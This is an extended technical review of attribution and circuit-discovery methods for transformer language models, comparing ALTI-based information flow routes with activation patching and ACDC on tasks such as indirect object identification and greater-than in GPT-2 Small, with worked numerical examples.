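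The comparison is also limited to encoders and grammatical agreement, and BERT has just 12 layers to correlate. The gap was much narrower when the scores were multiplied through all layers. Their correlation with the effect of blanking out each input word was then 0.26 for Value Zeroing and 0.17 for ALTI before fine-tuning, and 0.31 and 0.19 after it, which is low for both methods. Value Zeroing also has to recompute a layer for every source token, so using it would make tracing routes much slower. Still, the result gives some reason to distrust the score as a ranking of contributions within a single layer, and ALTI's own tests don't remove that doubt.

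### A share of the vector is not support for a word

The importance of an edge does not depend on which word the model predicted, because the trace starts from the final vector at the last position, which determines the logits of every word in the vocabulary. The routes are the same whether we ask why the model preferred "Mary" to "John" or why it preferred "Mary" to "the".

Suppose the final vector is (8, 2), the sum of (7, 0) from one component and (1, 2) from another. Their importances are 0.7 and 0.3. The model computes a word's logit as the dot product of the final vector and a vector for that word. If the vector for "Mary" is (1, 1) and the vector for "John" is (1, −1), the logits are 10 and 6. The first component adds 7 to both logits, so it doesn't affect the gap between them. The second adds 3 to "Mary" and −1 to "John", which accounts for the whole gap of 4, even though its importance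 is only 0.3.

Ferrando and colleagues acknowledged in the ALTI paper that, unlike gradients, ALTI can't explain why a model predicts one output class rather than another, because it stops at the last vector and leaves out the classifier on top.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, proposed a remedy for decoders a year before the paper on information flow routes. Their method, ALTI-Logit, divides the logit instead of the vector. The final vector is a sum, so the logit of a word w is a sum as well:

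logit of w = Σ (each block's output at the last position) · U_w + (starting vector) · U_w

U_w is the vector for the word w, and the first sum runs over all attention and feed-forward blocks. An attention block's output splits further into one term for each source position, so each position in each layer adds a specific amount to the logit. A head that lowers the right answer's logit has a negative contribution, whereas the importance formula might give it zero.

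Each source position's vector is a mixture of input tokens, so ALTI-Logit uses the multiplied ALTI scores to divide the credit among those tokens. In an example from the paper, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so its contribution is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. To explain why the model chose one word over another, researchers can calculate these contributions for both words and take the difference.

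Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues tested this contrastive version on sentences where a rule identifies the word that should determine the prediction. They ranked the preceding tokens by score and recorded the reciprocal rank of that word, which is 1 if it comes first, ½ if it comes second and so on. The table gives averages for GPT-2 Small. "Logit only" skips the division among input tokens and treats each position as if it still held only its own token.

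| Choice to explain | Average distance to the deciding word, in tokens | ALTI-Logit | Logit only | Best gradient or deletion method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which name receives the object (IOI) | 14.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| "The grandfathers of Diana drink" or "drinks" | 3.9 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| "that unlucky person" or "people" | 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
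| "these children" or "child" | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| "Even Danielle also" or "ever" | 3.2 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Accounting for the mixture helps with subject-verb agreement, where another noun can come between the subject and the verb, but makes the result worse when the deciding word is right next to the prediction. On the sentences with "even", both versions did worse than a random ranking in GPT-2 Small. In the much larger GPT-2 XL, ALTI-Logit rose to 0.71, above the random ranking's 0.59.

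A high value in this table means that the method picked the word a grammarian would pick, which may not be the word the model used. This matters less on IOI, because separate experiments with interventions have shown that GPT-2 Small copies the recipient's name from the first clause.

ALTI-Logit also did better than the gradient and deletion methods on longer, natural sentences with a verb to predict, but the original scores for those sentences are wrong. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the test had counted the first subject in the sentence as the right answer even when the verb belonged to a different subject. They built a corrected dataset of 29,000 examples, which raised ALTI-Logit's average score for GPT-2 Small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

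Arras and colleagues compared it with two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which also passes the logit back through the network in shares. LRP holds the attention weights constant, as ALTI-Logit does. AttnLRP instead passes part of the credit back to the queries and keys that produced the weights. Both continue through the feed-forward blocks, where ALTI-Logit stops. The average reciprocal ranks on the corrected data were:

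| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

AttnLRP ranks last of the three methods in both GPT-2 models and first in both Llama models. Arras and colleagues could not explain why, since most of the components are similar. The frozen attention weights did no harm in GPT-2, so they don't seem to explain the difference on their own. In the Llama examples the team inspected, ALTI-Logit assigned a lot of credit to both the start-of-text marker and the subject, while AttnLRP concentrated on the subject.

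ALTI-Logit couldn't simply replace the importance score, because it calculates direct contributions to a logit only for heads that write at the last position. A head that moves information between earlier positions has no direct effect on the logit. ALTI-Logit accounts for such a head only through the multiplied ALTI scores, which still don't depend on the predicted word. A trace could use direct effects on the logit to choose its first edges and the importance score to choose all the edges below them. The top of the graph would then be specific to "Mary" as opposed to "John", but the scores in the rest of the graph would still measure shares of vectors.

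## Tracing back from the prediction and dropping weak edges

An importance score covers a single edge into a single node. To turn these scores into routes, Ferrando and Voita start at the prediction and work down the graph, discarding weak edges as they go. The search has one setting, the threshold τ, which is the minimum importance an edge needs:

1. Start with a list that contains one node, the last position's vector after the final layer.
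2. For each node on the list, look up the importance of every edge that leads into it.
3. If an edge's importance is above τ, add the edge to the routes and put the node it comes from on a list for the next round.
4. Make that list the current one and return to step 2. Stop when the list is empty.

Every edge comes from half a layer below, so each round of the search moves down half a layer. The search takes 24 rounds to reach the input in GPT-2 Small and 64 in Llama 2-7B. If several surviving edges lead to the same node, the search adds that node to its list only once.

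### A worked example

A hypothetical model with two layers and one attention head per layer has a graph of 15 nodes and 30 edges when it reads the three tokens "Mary went to". Nine of those edges can't affect the prediction, because they lead to the vectors of "Mary" and "went" in the last layer, which the model doesn't use to predict the word after "to". The search could reach the other 21.

With τ = 0.04 and made-up importances, the search goes like this:

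| Round | Node | Incoming edges | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "to" after layer 2 | residual 0.70, feed-forward 0.30 | both |
| 2 | "to" after attention in layer 2 | residual 0.60, "Mary" 0.35, "to" 0.03, "went" 0.02 | residual, "Mary" |
| 3 | "Mary" after layer 1 | residual 0.55, feed-forward 0.45 | both |
| 3 | "to" after layer 1 | residual 0.97, feed-forward 0.03 | residual |
| 4 | "Mary" after attention in layer 1 | residual 0.80, "Mary" 0.20 | both |
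| 4 | "to" after attention in layer 1 | residual 0.72, "went" 0.25, "to" 0.02, "Mary" 0.01 | residual, "went" |

The search has now reached the starting vectors, which have no incoming edges, so it stops with 11 edges.

In round 2 the search drops the edge from "went", and it never visits that token's vector after layer 1. But "went" enters the routes in round 4, because the head in layer 1 copied information from "went" into the vector at "to". Dropping an edge removes only that connection, so the token at its other end can still enter the routes through another edge lower down.

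Raising τ to 0.4 leaves only the four residual edges at "to", so the graph shows no information arriving from any other token. In round 2, the edge from "Mary" has a weight of 0.35 and falls below the threshold, which also removes everything that happened at "Mary" from the graph. A cut near the top of the graph can therefore remove much more than a cut near the input.

### Several heads between the same two positions

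A real model has many heads in each layer, and several can carry information between the same two positions. Ferrando and Voita compare each head's sub-edge with τ separately, rather than comparing the heads' total importance with τ. They remove every sub-edge below τ, and the residual edge too if it is below τ. They then rescale the remaining importances to add up to 1 before summing those of the heads that join the same two positions. Rescaling can only raise the surviving scores, so no remaining connection is below τ.

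The order can matter a great deal in principle. Suppose that at one node in GPT-2 Small the residual connection has an importance of 0.55, one head contributes 0.09 from "Mary", and all twelve heads contribute 0.03 each from "John". With τ = 0.04, the two orders give different graphs:

| Source | Total before filtering | Filter first, then rescale and add | Add first, then filter |
|---|---|---|---|
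| Residual connection | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| "Mary" | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| "John" | 12 × 0.03 = 0.36 | dropped | 0.36 |

"John" contributed four times as much as "Mary", but when filtering comes first, it removes "John" and keeps "Mary". The rescaled numbers add up to 1, so the finished graph doesn't show that over a third of the node's importance is missing.

Ferrando and Voita noticed no significant differences between the two orders, though they give no figures. This is plausible if one or two heads usually account for most of what passes between two positions, but less so if many heads contribute. Filtering first has the practical advantage that the routes consist of particular heads. With adding first, a surviving connection could contain twelve heads with no indication of which ones mattered.

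### Choosing the threshold

Ferrando and Voita use three values of τ:

| τ | Where they use it | Most edges that can survive at one node |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Drawn graphs for the two standard tasks, in GPT-2 Small and the similar-sized OPT-125m | 24 |
| 0.03 | How often each head appears in GPT-2 Small's routes on those tasks | 33 |
| 0.01 | Drawn graphs and head frequencies for Llama 2-7B | 99 |

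The last column follows because the importances at a node add up to 1. For example, if 25 edges each had an importance above 0.04, their importances would add up to more than 1.

They don't explain how they chose these values or give a rule for choosing one. The software doesn't supply a rule either. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents an interactive viewer for the routes, where the user changes the threshold to make the graph denser or sparser. The tool's programming interface requires the user to pass in a threshold.

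A fixed τ also becomes stricter as the prompt gets longer, because the importance that doesn't go to the residual connection is divided among more sub-edges. A layer of GPT-2 Small has 180 sub-edges at the 15th position of a prompt and 1,200 at the 100th. Individual importances won't fall in proportion, since real heads concentrate on a few positions. Models with more heads per layer also have more sub-edges at each position, which is a reason to use a lower threshold for Llama 2-7B than for GPT-2 Small.

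The threshold also determines each head's activation frequency, which Ferrando and Voita use to compare heads over many sentences. They count a head as activated on an example if at least one of its sub-edges is in the routes, and its activation frequency is the share of examples on which it is activated.

This measure ignores how far a head's sub-edges exceed the threshold. At τ = 0.03, a head with one sub-edge at 0.031 counts the same as a head with five sub-edges at 0.15. The measure can also change abruptly with τ. A head whose strongest sub-edge is 0.035 in every sentence has a frequency of 1 at τ = 0.03 and 0 at τ = 0.04. Frequencies at several thresholds would show which heads are this close to the threshold, but Ferrando and Voita give them at only one threshold per experiment.

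The Llama 2 analysis scored the edges into every position's vectors in the full graph instead of tracing back from one prediction. The frequencies for that model therefore seem to measure how often a head affects any residual stream, whether or not the head lies on a route to a particular word.

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse or Dense?*, looked for the effect of τ on a large scale. They ran the same backward search on 13 models with between 0.5 and 13 billion parameters, using 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia text of about 20 words each. For every fragment they extracted a graph at each of 15 thresholds. They then ran the model with all the dropped edges set to zero and compared its output with the original:

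error = ½ Σ |P(v) − P′(v)|

P(v) is the probability the full model gives to token v, P′(v) is the probability it gives with only the kept edges, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. An error of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and an error of 1 means no token has a nonzero probability in both.

The error fell roughly in a straight line as the graphs grew. It did not drop sharply and then level off, as it should if τ had a natural value. In OLMo2-7B, one of the models, a threshold that kept 30% of edges on average was enough to recover the most likely next token, but most of the other probabilities were still wrong. Kervadec and colleagues concluded that language models generally use a large part of their computation for each prediction.

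They replaced the importance score with the plain ℓ1 norm of each edge's vector, so their thresholds can't be compared with 0.04. They made the change after finding that the original kind of score poorly predicted which edges preserve the output.

### A budget instead of a threshold

A few months later, the same group reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026). Their method, s-Trace, still searches backwards from the prediction, but the number of edges is fixed in advance. At each step it adds the highest-scoring edge leading into any node it has reached so far, and it stops when it has added that number of edges.

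In the "Mary went to" example, this search would first add the four residual edges at "to", which have scores of 0.70, 0.60, 0.97 and 0.72 and lead down to the input. It would then add the edge from "Mary", which has a score of 0.35. With a budget of five edges, the search would stop there, before connecting that edge to the input. It would need two more edges to complete the path to the starting vector of "Mary".

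Kervadec and colleagues also changed the score by dividing the length of each edge's vector by the total length of all the vectors entering the same node. On ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they found that about 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token. With 1%, they recovered the top 40% to 60% of the probability. Beyond 1%, the error fell slowly. For a 100-token prompt in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the graph has about 5 million edges, so 0.1% would still be about 5,000 edges.

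The 30% in the earlier paper is one point on a curve, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.1% here, but the gap is still enormous. The texts, the models and the search order all changed between the two papers, but the switch from raw lengths to shares probably explains a large part of the gap. A single cut-off on raw length favours any part of the network where vectors are long. Ferrando and Voita's importance is also a share, so the later result is the closer comparison. Both results suggest that the size of the routes at some τ is not a reliable measure of how much computation a prediction needed, because that size depends heavily on how one selects the edges.

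Kervadec and colleagues also tested a score adapted from Ferrando and Voita's proximity. It left a larger error than vector length did at the same graph size. In ALTI's own tests on BERT and related models, by contrast, distance-based scores clearly beat length. One possible reason is that proximity assigns zero to a component that only erases information, even though removing that component changes the output, while length assigns it a positive score. The tests also differed in method. ALTI's involved deleting input words and measuring the effect on one class, while these involved removing edges inside the model and measuring the effect on every token's probability.

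Limiting the edges with either a budget or a threshold requires choosing a number. A budget makes graphs easier to compare because every prompt gets the same number of edges, while a threshold lets the size vary, which can be informative if some predictions use more of the model than others.

### Feed-forward blocks and the threshold

Feed-forward blocks pass the threshold more easily than attention heads because they aren't split into sub-edges. For example, if an attention block's importance of 0.36 is split evenly across twelve sub-edges, each has 0.03 and is dropped at τ = 0.04, while a feed-forward block with the same total importance is kept as a single edge.

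Kervadec and colleagues found a similar imbalance. Attention edges made up over 99% of all edges, but only about half of those in the small graphs that recovered Qwen3-14B's most likely token. The rest of the edges in these small graphs were residual (about 30%) and feed-forward (about 20%).

Ferrando and Voita suggest setting separate thresholds for feed-forward and attention edges, but did not try it. A higher threshold for feed-forward edges would remove feed-forward blocks from the finished graph without changing which tokens or heads the search finds. The feed-forward edge and the residual edge beside it come from the same node, so the search continues from that node as long as either edge is kept. A lower threshold for attention edges would have a much larger effect, because it would let the search reach positions it otherwise never visits.

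### Single edges and whole paths

The search keeps or drops each edge based only on the share it contributes to the node directly above it, regardless of how much that node mattered to the prediction.

Suppose a path has three edges, each with an importance of 0.05. A threshold of τ = 0.04 keeps all three, although their product is only 0.000125. Another path has edges of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.03. It loses the 0.03 edge, although its product is 0.0243, about 194 times as large. If that edge is at the top of the path, the search also misses the two strong edges below it, unless it reaches them by another route.

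ALTI does take whole paths into account, because it multiplies its scores across layers as attention rollout does. Ferrando and colleagues use one matrix per layer:

R = C_L · C_(L−1) · … · C₁

Each row of a matrix C gives the shares that one position takes from every position in the layer below, including itself.

In the "Mary went to" example, "to" takes 0.35 from "Mary", 0.02 from "went" and 0.63 from itself in layer 2, counting the residual connection as part of the last share. In layer 1 it takes 0.01, 0.25 and 0.74. "Mary" can take information only from itself. Suppose that "went", which the search didn't visit, takes 0.1 from "Mary" and 0.9 from itself. The totals are then

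- "Mary": 0.35 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.63 × 0.01 ≈ 0.358
- "went": 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.63 × 0.25 ≈ 0.176
- "to": 0.63 × 0.74 ≈ 0.466

These add up to 1. The paths that survived τ = 0.04 account for about 0.915 of that total, using the importances before any rescaling. The loss is small over two layers, but it compounds with depth. If the search dropped 5% of the importance in every layer, the surviving paths would hold about 54% of the total after 12 layers and 19% after 32, even though the graph would look nearly complete at each step. These figures are calculated from invented shares, and Ferrando and Voita don't report how much of the total their routes retain.

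Multiplication also has a weakness: it is accurate only if a head that copies from a vector copies everything in that vector in proportion. A head's value matrix shrinks the vector so much that the head copies little of what the vector contains. An early head might write a small signal that makes up 5% of a vector, and a later head might read only that signal. The product would attribute 5% of what the later head copied to the early head, when the early head was responsible for all of it. The local rule keeps the early head's edge because 0.05 is above the threshold.

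However, the local rule also keeps many edges that have little to do with the prediction, because once a position enters the routes, even at 0.05, the search examines everything below it as thoroughly as the main path.

A compromise would be to give each node a running total, which multiplies the edge importances along each path from the prediction down to that node and sums the results over all paths. An edge would be kept only if its importance times the total of the node above exceeds some cut-off. This needs no further forward pass. With a cut-off of 0.01, the path with edges of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.03 would be kept, while the path of three 0.05 edges would lose all but its first edge. But this method makes the same assumption of proportional copying as ALTI, so it would also discard small signals that a later head reads selectively.

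## Comparison with hand-made circuits on two tasks

Ferrando and Voita first tested the routes on IOI and greater-than, two tasks for which other researchers had already found circuits in GPT-2 Small by patching. They report that the routes include the same task-specific heads, along with others that patching did not find. They also use the greater-than results to argue that patching is fragile, but their experiment only weakly supports this.

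### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-2 Small finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the classes work like this:

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
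| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
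| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to the same name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

Wang and colleagues found the heads by path patching, with three unrelated names as the contrast. Patching a head's direct path to the logits greatly reduced the logit gap for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and greatly increased it for 10.7 and 11.10. To check that the first three copy names in general, they applied each head's combined matrix W_OV to the vectors of name tokens and converted the results to logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

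They then patched each earlier head's path to the name movers' queries, which help determine where the name movers attend. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had the largest effects. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

These S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass on John's name and the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the effects of name and position by patching in the heads' outputs from sentences in which one of the two was reversed. Reversing the name information lowered the logit gap from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing the position information instead lowered it to −0.99, so the model favoured "John". With further patching, they traced the position information back to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and then to the previous-token heads, which the induction heads need. Induction heads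 complete repeated patterns by making B more likely after A B … A. In the IOI circuit, their output mainly marks where the repeated name stood.

The backup name movers were a surprise. Knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit gap by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

If the model works by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. GPT-2 Small then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%.

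### How good is the 87% score?

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues kept its heads running normally at the token positions where the circuit uses them, which is 1.1% of all pairs of head and position. They replaced all other head outputs with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, but did not replace the outputs of any feed-forward blocks. The logit gap fell by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the gap.

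That score doesn't establish that these are the right 26 heads. A 13-head circuit, without the backup and negative name movers and with only two heads each from the duplicate-token and induction classes, scored within 0.1 of the full model.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, knocking out the same heads in the circuit and in the full model should have the same effect. It did for randomly chosen sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for sets that would make the two disagree, they found differences of up to 3.09 in the logit gap, compared with the full model's average gap of 3.56.

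Even so, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), which examines how components interact in activation patching, describes the IOI circuit as the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, partly because Wang and colleagues worked out by hand what each group of heads does and at which positions. The circuit is a good reference, but a method that disagrees with it on a few heads is not necessarily wrong.

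### The greater-than circuit

Hanna and colleagues also worked backwards from the logits, patching in activations from the sentence with 1701 in place of 1732. The largest direct effects came from the feed-forward blocks of layers 8 to 11 and from head 9.1. A feed-forward block only receives input from its own position, so some attention heads must move the start year there. By patching paths into the blocks, they identified these heads as 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11, as well as 9.1.

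Hanna and colleagues multiplied each component's output by the matrix that produces the logits, to see which years the component favours. The heads favour the start year, 32 in this example. The feed-forward blocks of layers 9 and 10 favour all years above it, and the block of layer 11 favours roughly the next fifty. The heads therefore supply the start year, and the feed-forward blocks compare other years with it. Layer 8's block affects the logits mostly through the later blocks. Patching its direct path to the logits reduced performance by 14%, while patching its paths through the other blocks reduced it by 39%.

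In the final test, the circuit's paths received the original sentence and the rest of the model received the 1701 version. The model put 72.7 percentage points more probability on years after the start year than on other years, about 89% of its normal 81.7 points. When the inputs were swapped, this difference was −36.6 points.

The circuit also runs on prompts where a later year is wrong. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 Small still predicts years above 32, using the same components.

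### The routes on IOI

Ferrando and Voita measured each head's activation frequency at τ = 0.03 on IOI sentences and on the contrastive template with three different names.

On the IOI sentences, the routes consist largely of heads from the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. Several heads outside that circuit also appear in the routes for nearly every sentence. They disappear when Ferrando and Voita subtract each head's frequency on the contrastive template, which suggests that they do something required for both prompts. Patching misses any component that does exactly the same thing on both. Finding such heads helps if the aim is to see everything that contributed to the prediction, but their presence in the routes doesn't establish that they are necessary for it.

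The previous-token heads are also important in both conditions. Ferrando and Voita conclude that these heads are not specific to IOI, and present this as something patching doesn't show. They are right in the sense that the heads record the previous token in all sorts of text, but two of them are in the IOI circuit because patching them affects the answer.

On the IOI sentence, a previous-token head writes "John" into the vector at "went", and an induction head at the second "John" can then find the match. If the contrastive sentence is "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", the same head writes "Bob" into the vector at "went", but nothing later in the sentence matches it. The head contributes about as much in both cases, but the information helps the model find the repeated name only in the first.

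An invented example shows how the subtraction can miss this. Suppose the residual stream holds (5, 5), and a head adds (3, 0) on the IOI sentence and (0, 3) on the contrastive one. Its importance is 3/13, or about 0.23, on both, so the difference is zero. Suppose also that the model's preference for "Mary" equals the first coordinate minus the second. On the IOI sentence, that preference is 3. Patching in the head's output from the contrastive sentence changes it to −3, which reverses the answer.

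Subtracting frequencies finds heads that contribute more often in one condition, while patching finds heads whose output in one condition can't substitute for their output in the other. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, classifies information flow routes as "non-counterfactual-based and non-causal". Adding a contrastive template doesn't change this, because subtraction still doesn't insert anything from one run into the other.

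The agreement also covers only heads, not the connections between them. A central claim about the IOI circuit is that the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. The information flow graph treats attention weights as fixed, so it can't show that influence even when the routes include the S-inhibition heads.

### No measure of agreement

Ferrando and Voita present the comparison in plots that show how often each head is activated and mark the heads from the published circuits. They report neither precision (the share of the heads in the routes that belong to the circuit) nor recall (the share of the circuit's heads that the routes contain). The statement that the routes "largely consist of" known heads gives a rough idea of precision, but not of how many of the 26 heads the routes contain.

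The overlap is also hard to interpret without the total number of heads in the routes. For example, if 100 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads passed the threshold, a random choice of 100 heads would include about 18 of the 26.

Other researchers have measured this kind of agreement. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) compares its rankings of heads with the IOI circuit using ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen circuit head scores higher than a randomly chosen other head. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Activation frequencies could serve as the scores in such a test, so it would need no new experiments. (The paper's list of the 26 heads includes 11.0 where Wang and colleagues have 11.10, apparently a slip.)

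Precision and recall would need careful interpretation here. Eight of the 26 heads are backup name movers, and some of those have little effect until an intervention disables the regular name movers. A method that describes the undisturbed model might be right to omit them, but each omission would lower recall. Including the generic heads would likewise lower precision, even if the model uses them. Reporting agreement separately for each class of head would be more informative, but Ferrando and Voita don't do this.

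The researchers also drew the routes for both tasks in OPT-125m, a Meta model with the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 Small, and describe them as similar to GPT-2 Small's. This suggests that the routes are not specific to one model. It doesn't test their accuracy in OPT-125m, because there was no patched circuit for that model to compare them with.

### Greater-than with "01" and "00"

On the greater-than task, the heads that Hanna and colleagues found are among the most important in the routes, but many other heads are important too. The plots cover only attention heads, so they leave out the feed-forward blocks that do the greater-than comparison.

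Ferrando and Voita then measured the frequencies with two different contrasts. The greater-than heads remained important when the start year ended in 01, as in the patching experiments, but became less important when it ended in 00. Ferrando and Voita say the first result contradicts Hanna and colleagues but makes sense, because the model still has to choose a number above 01. They conclude from the difference between the two contrasts that patching is fragile and its results subjective, since the results depend on the template a researcher chooses.

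The result with 01 is consistent with the circuit. On the 1701 sentence, the components are meant to keep working, but with a different year. The patched heads matter because they carry "01" instead of "32", and a head that fetches the start year should be active on both sentences.

Hanna and colleagues found that the heads attend less to the last two digits of the start year when those digits are 01, which suggests that the heads contribute somewhat less in that case. Activation frequency would not show such a decrease as long as the heads stayed above the threshold.

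The result with 00 has a more serious problem. GPT-2 encodes 1700 as a single token, which is why Hanna and colleagues left out such years. In ordinary text, "from the year 1700" has no separate token for the last two digits, the token that the greater-than heads normally attend to. Those heads could become less important simply because that token is missing.

Ferrando and Voita don't say how they handled this. They could have forced the split into "17" and "00", but GPT-2 would almost never have seen that pair of tokens during training. Either way, the 00 prompt differs from the others in more than its start year.

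Their explanation is that 01 still requires greater-than reasoning, since 00 would be a wrong answer. But the two prompts differ by only one ending, since 00 and 01 are too low after 1701 and only 00 is too low after 1700. It seems unlikely that one ending out of a hundred determines whether the model needs these heads, especially as they fetch the year rather than compare it. The missing token is a more plausible cause, although nobody seems to have tested it.

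Years in the 20th century could provide such a test, because GPT-2 usually encodes those as single tokens too. The prompt "The war lasted from the year 1932 to the year 19" requires a comparison but has no separate "32" token. If the same heads became less important on prompts like this, the way GPT-2 splits years would be enough to explain the result with 00.

### Is patching fragile?

The experiment with 01 and 00 didn't involve any patching. The activation frequency of heads in the routes changed between the two contrasts, which directly shows only that the routes depend on the prompt. Subtracting frequencies also requires a contrastive template, so the same objection about subjective choices applies to that use of the method. Ferrando and Voita mainly use the routes on a single prompt without a contrast, which avoids the objection.

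Patching results depend on the contrast. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, induction head 5.5 ranks second among all heads on IOI when the contrast uses three unrelated names. When the contrast instead replaces a token with a comparable one, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26. Anyone who had used only the second contrast would probably have left this whole class of heads out of the circuit.

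The paper explains the difference by noting that nearly all of these heads' effect comes from interactions with other components, and that these interactions almost vanish under the second contrast. The paper treats the contrast with three names as good experimental design because it targets the detection of repeated names. Calling the results subjective goes too far if researchers state which contrast they used and what it removes. But a researcher who doesn't yet know how a model performs a task may not know which contrast to choose, so a method that can start without one has an advantage.

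### How circuits vary with the inputs

The sentences from which researchers extract a circuit matter as well. Hanna and colleagues tried their circuit on other prompts with the same kind of answer, cutting all connections outside it:

| Prompt | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
| A price range for a luxury good, from $1732 to $17… | 88.9% |
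| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | 67.8% |

On the number sequence, the model also used the feed-forward block of layer 7 and two more heads. Adding those raised the figure to 90.3%. All these prompts therefore share much of the circuit, but a circuit from one template can lack parts the model uses on another.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a smaller change with their 75 circuits for a copying task, which is to predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token appears in the training data and added a control condition that sampled tokens according to their frequency. They used an automated patching method to extract three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

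The circuits differed from band to band, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger. But repeated extractions from the same band also gave different circuits. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Swapping experiments also showed that internal activations were interchangeable between bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method picks one of many subgraphs that perform the same function.

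A test like this could also miss real differences, so they trained small models on an artificial task in which a cue tells the model whether to copy from the prompt or answer from memory. In six models that used different components for the two rules, the procedure detected differences in both the circuits and their functions. They found no such functional differences on the copying task.

These results partly support Ferrando and Voita's criticism. The exact edges that patching finds can change with the choice of words, and even from one run to the next. But a different set of edges doesn't necessarily mean a different explanation of how the model works. Likewise, if information flow routes have different edges for two groups of sentences, the model may still be doing the same thing in both.

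Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that how a circuit is tested can greatly change its score. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept all outgoing connections of the selected components than when they kept only the selected edges. Wang and colleagues' 87% comes from the more lenient kind of test, because they kept whole heads and every feed-forward block. Hanna and colleagues restricted the original input to particular paths, so their 89% comes from a stricter test. Ferrando and Voita reported neither kind of score for their routes on these two tasks in the original comparison, which relies on plots of how often heads appear in the routes.

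## Speed, and comparison with automated patching

Ferrando and Voita say that their method is about 100 times faster than patching. The figure comes from a single comparison with ACDC, a program that automates the patching search. Approximations to patching that take much less compute already existed by then, and they need only a few more passes through the model than the routes do. A more lasting difference is that the routes, unlike most of these methods, don't require an altered prompt or a chosen answer.

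### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, noticed that researchers who found circuits by hand had all followed much the same routine. They chose a task and a way to measure success, decided how finely to divide the model, and then patched one connection after another until only the necessary ones remained. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) takes over the patching. The researcher supplies a set of prompts, an altered version of each prompt, a graph of the model's components and a threshold τ. The program then works like this:

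1. Run the model on the altered prompts and store all activations.
2. Start with the full graph, at the output.
3. Pick one edge that leads into the current node. Replace what it carries with the stored value, run the model on the original prompts, and compare the output with the full model's.
4. If the replacement moved the output away from the full model's by less than τ, remove the edge for good. It will carry the altered value in all later tests. Otherwise, restore it.
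5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node down, until the search reaches the input.

ACDC normally measures the distance between the two outputs by their KL divergence,

D = Σ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v))

where P(v) is the probability the full model gives to token v, Q(v) is the probability it gives with the removed edges altered, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. D is zero if the two distributions are identical. An edge goes if removing it raises D by less than τ.

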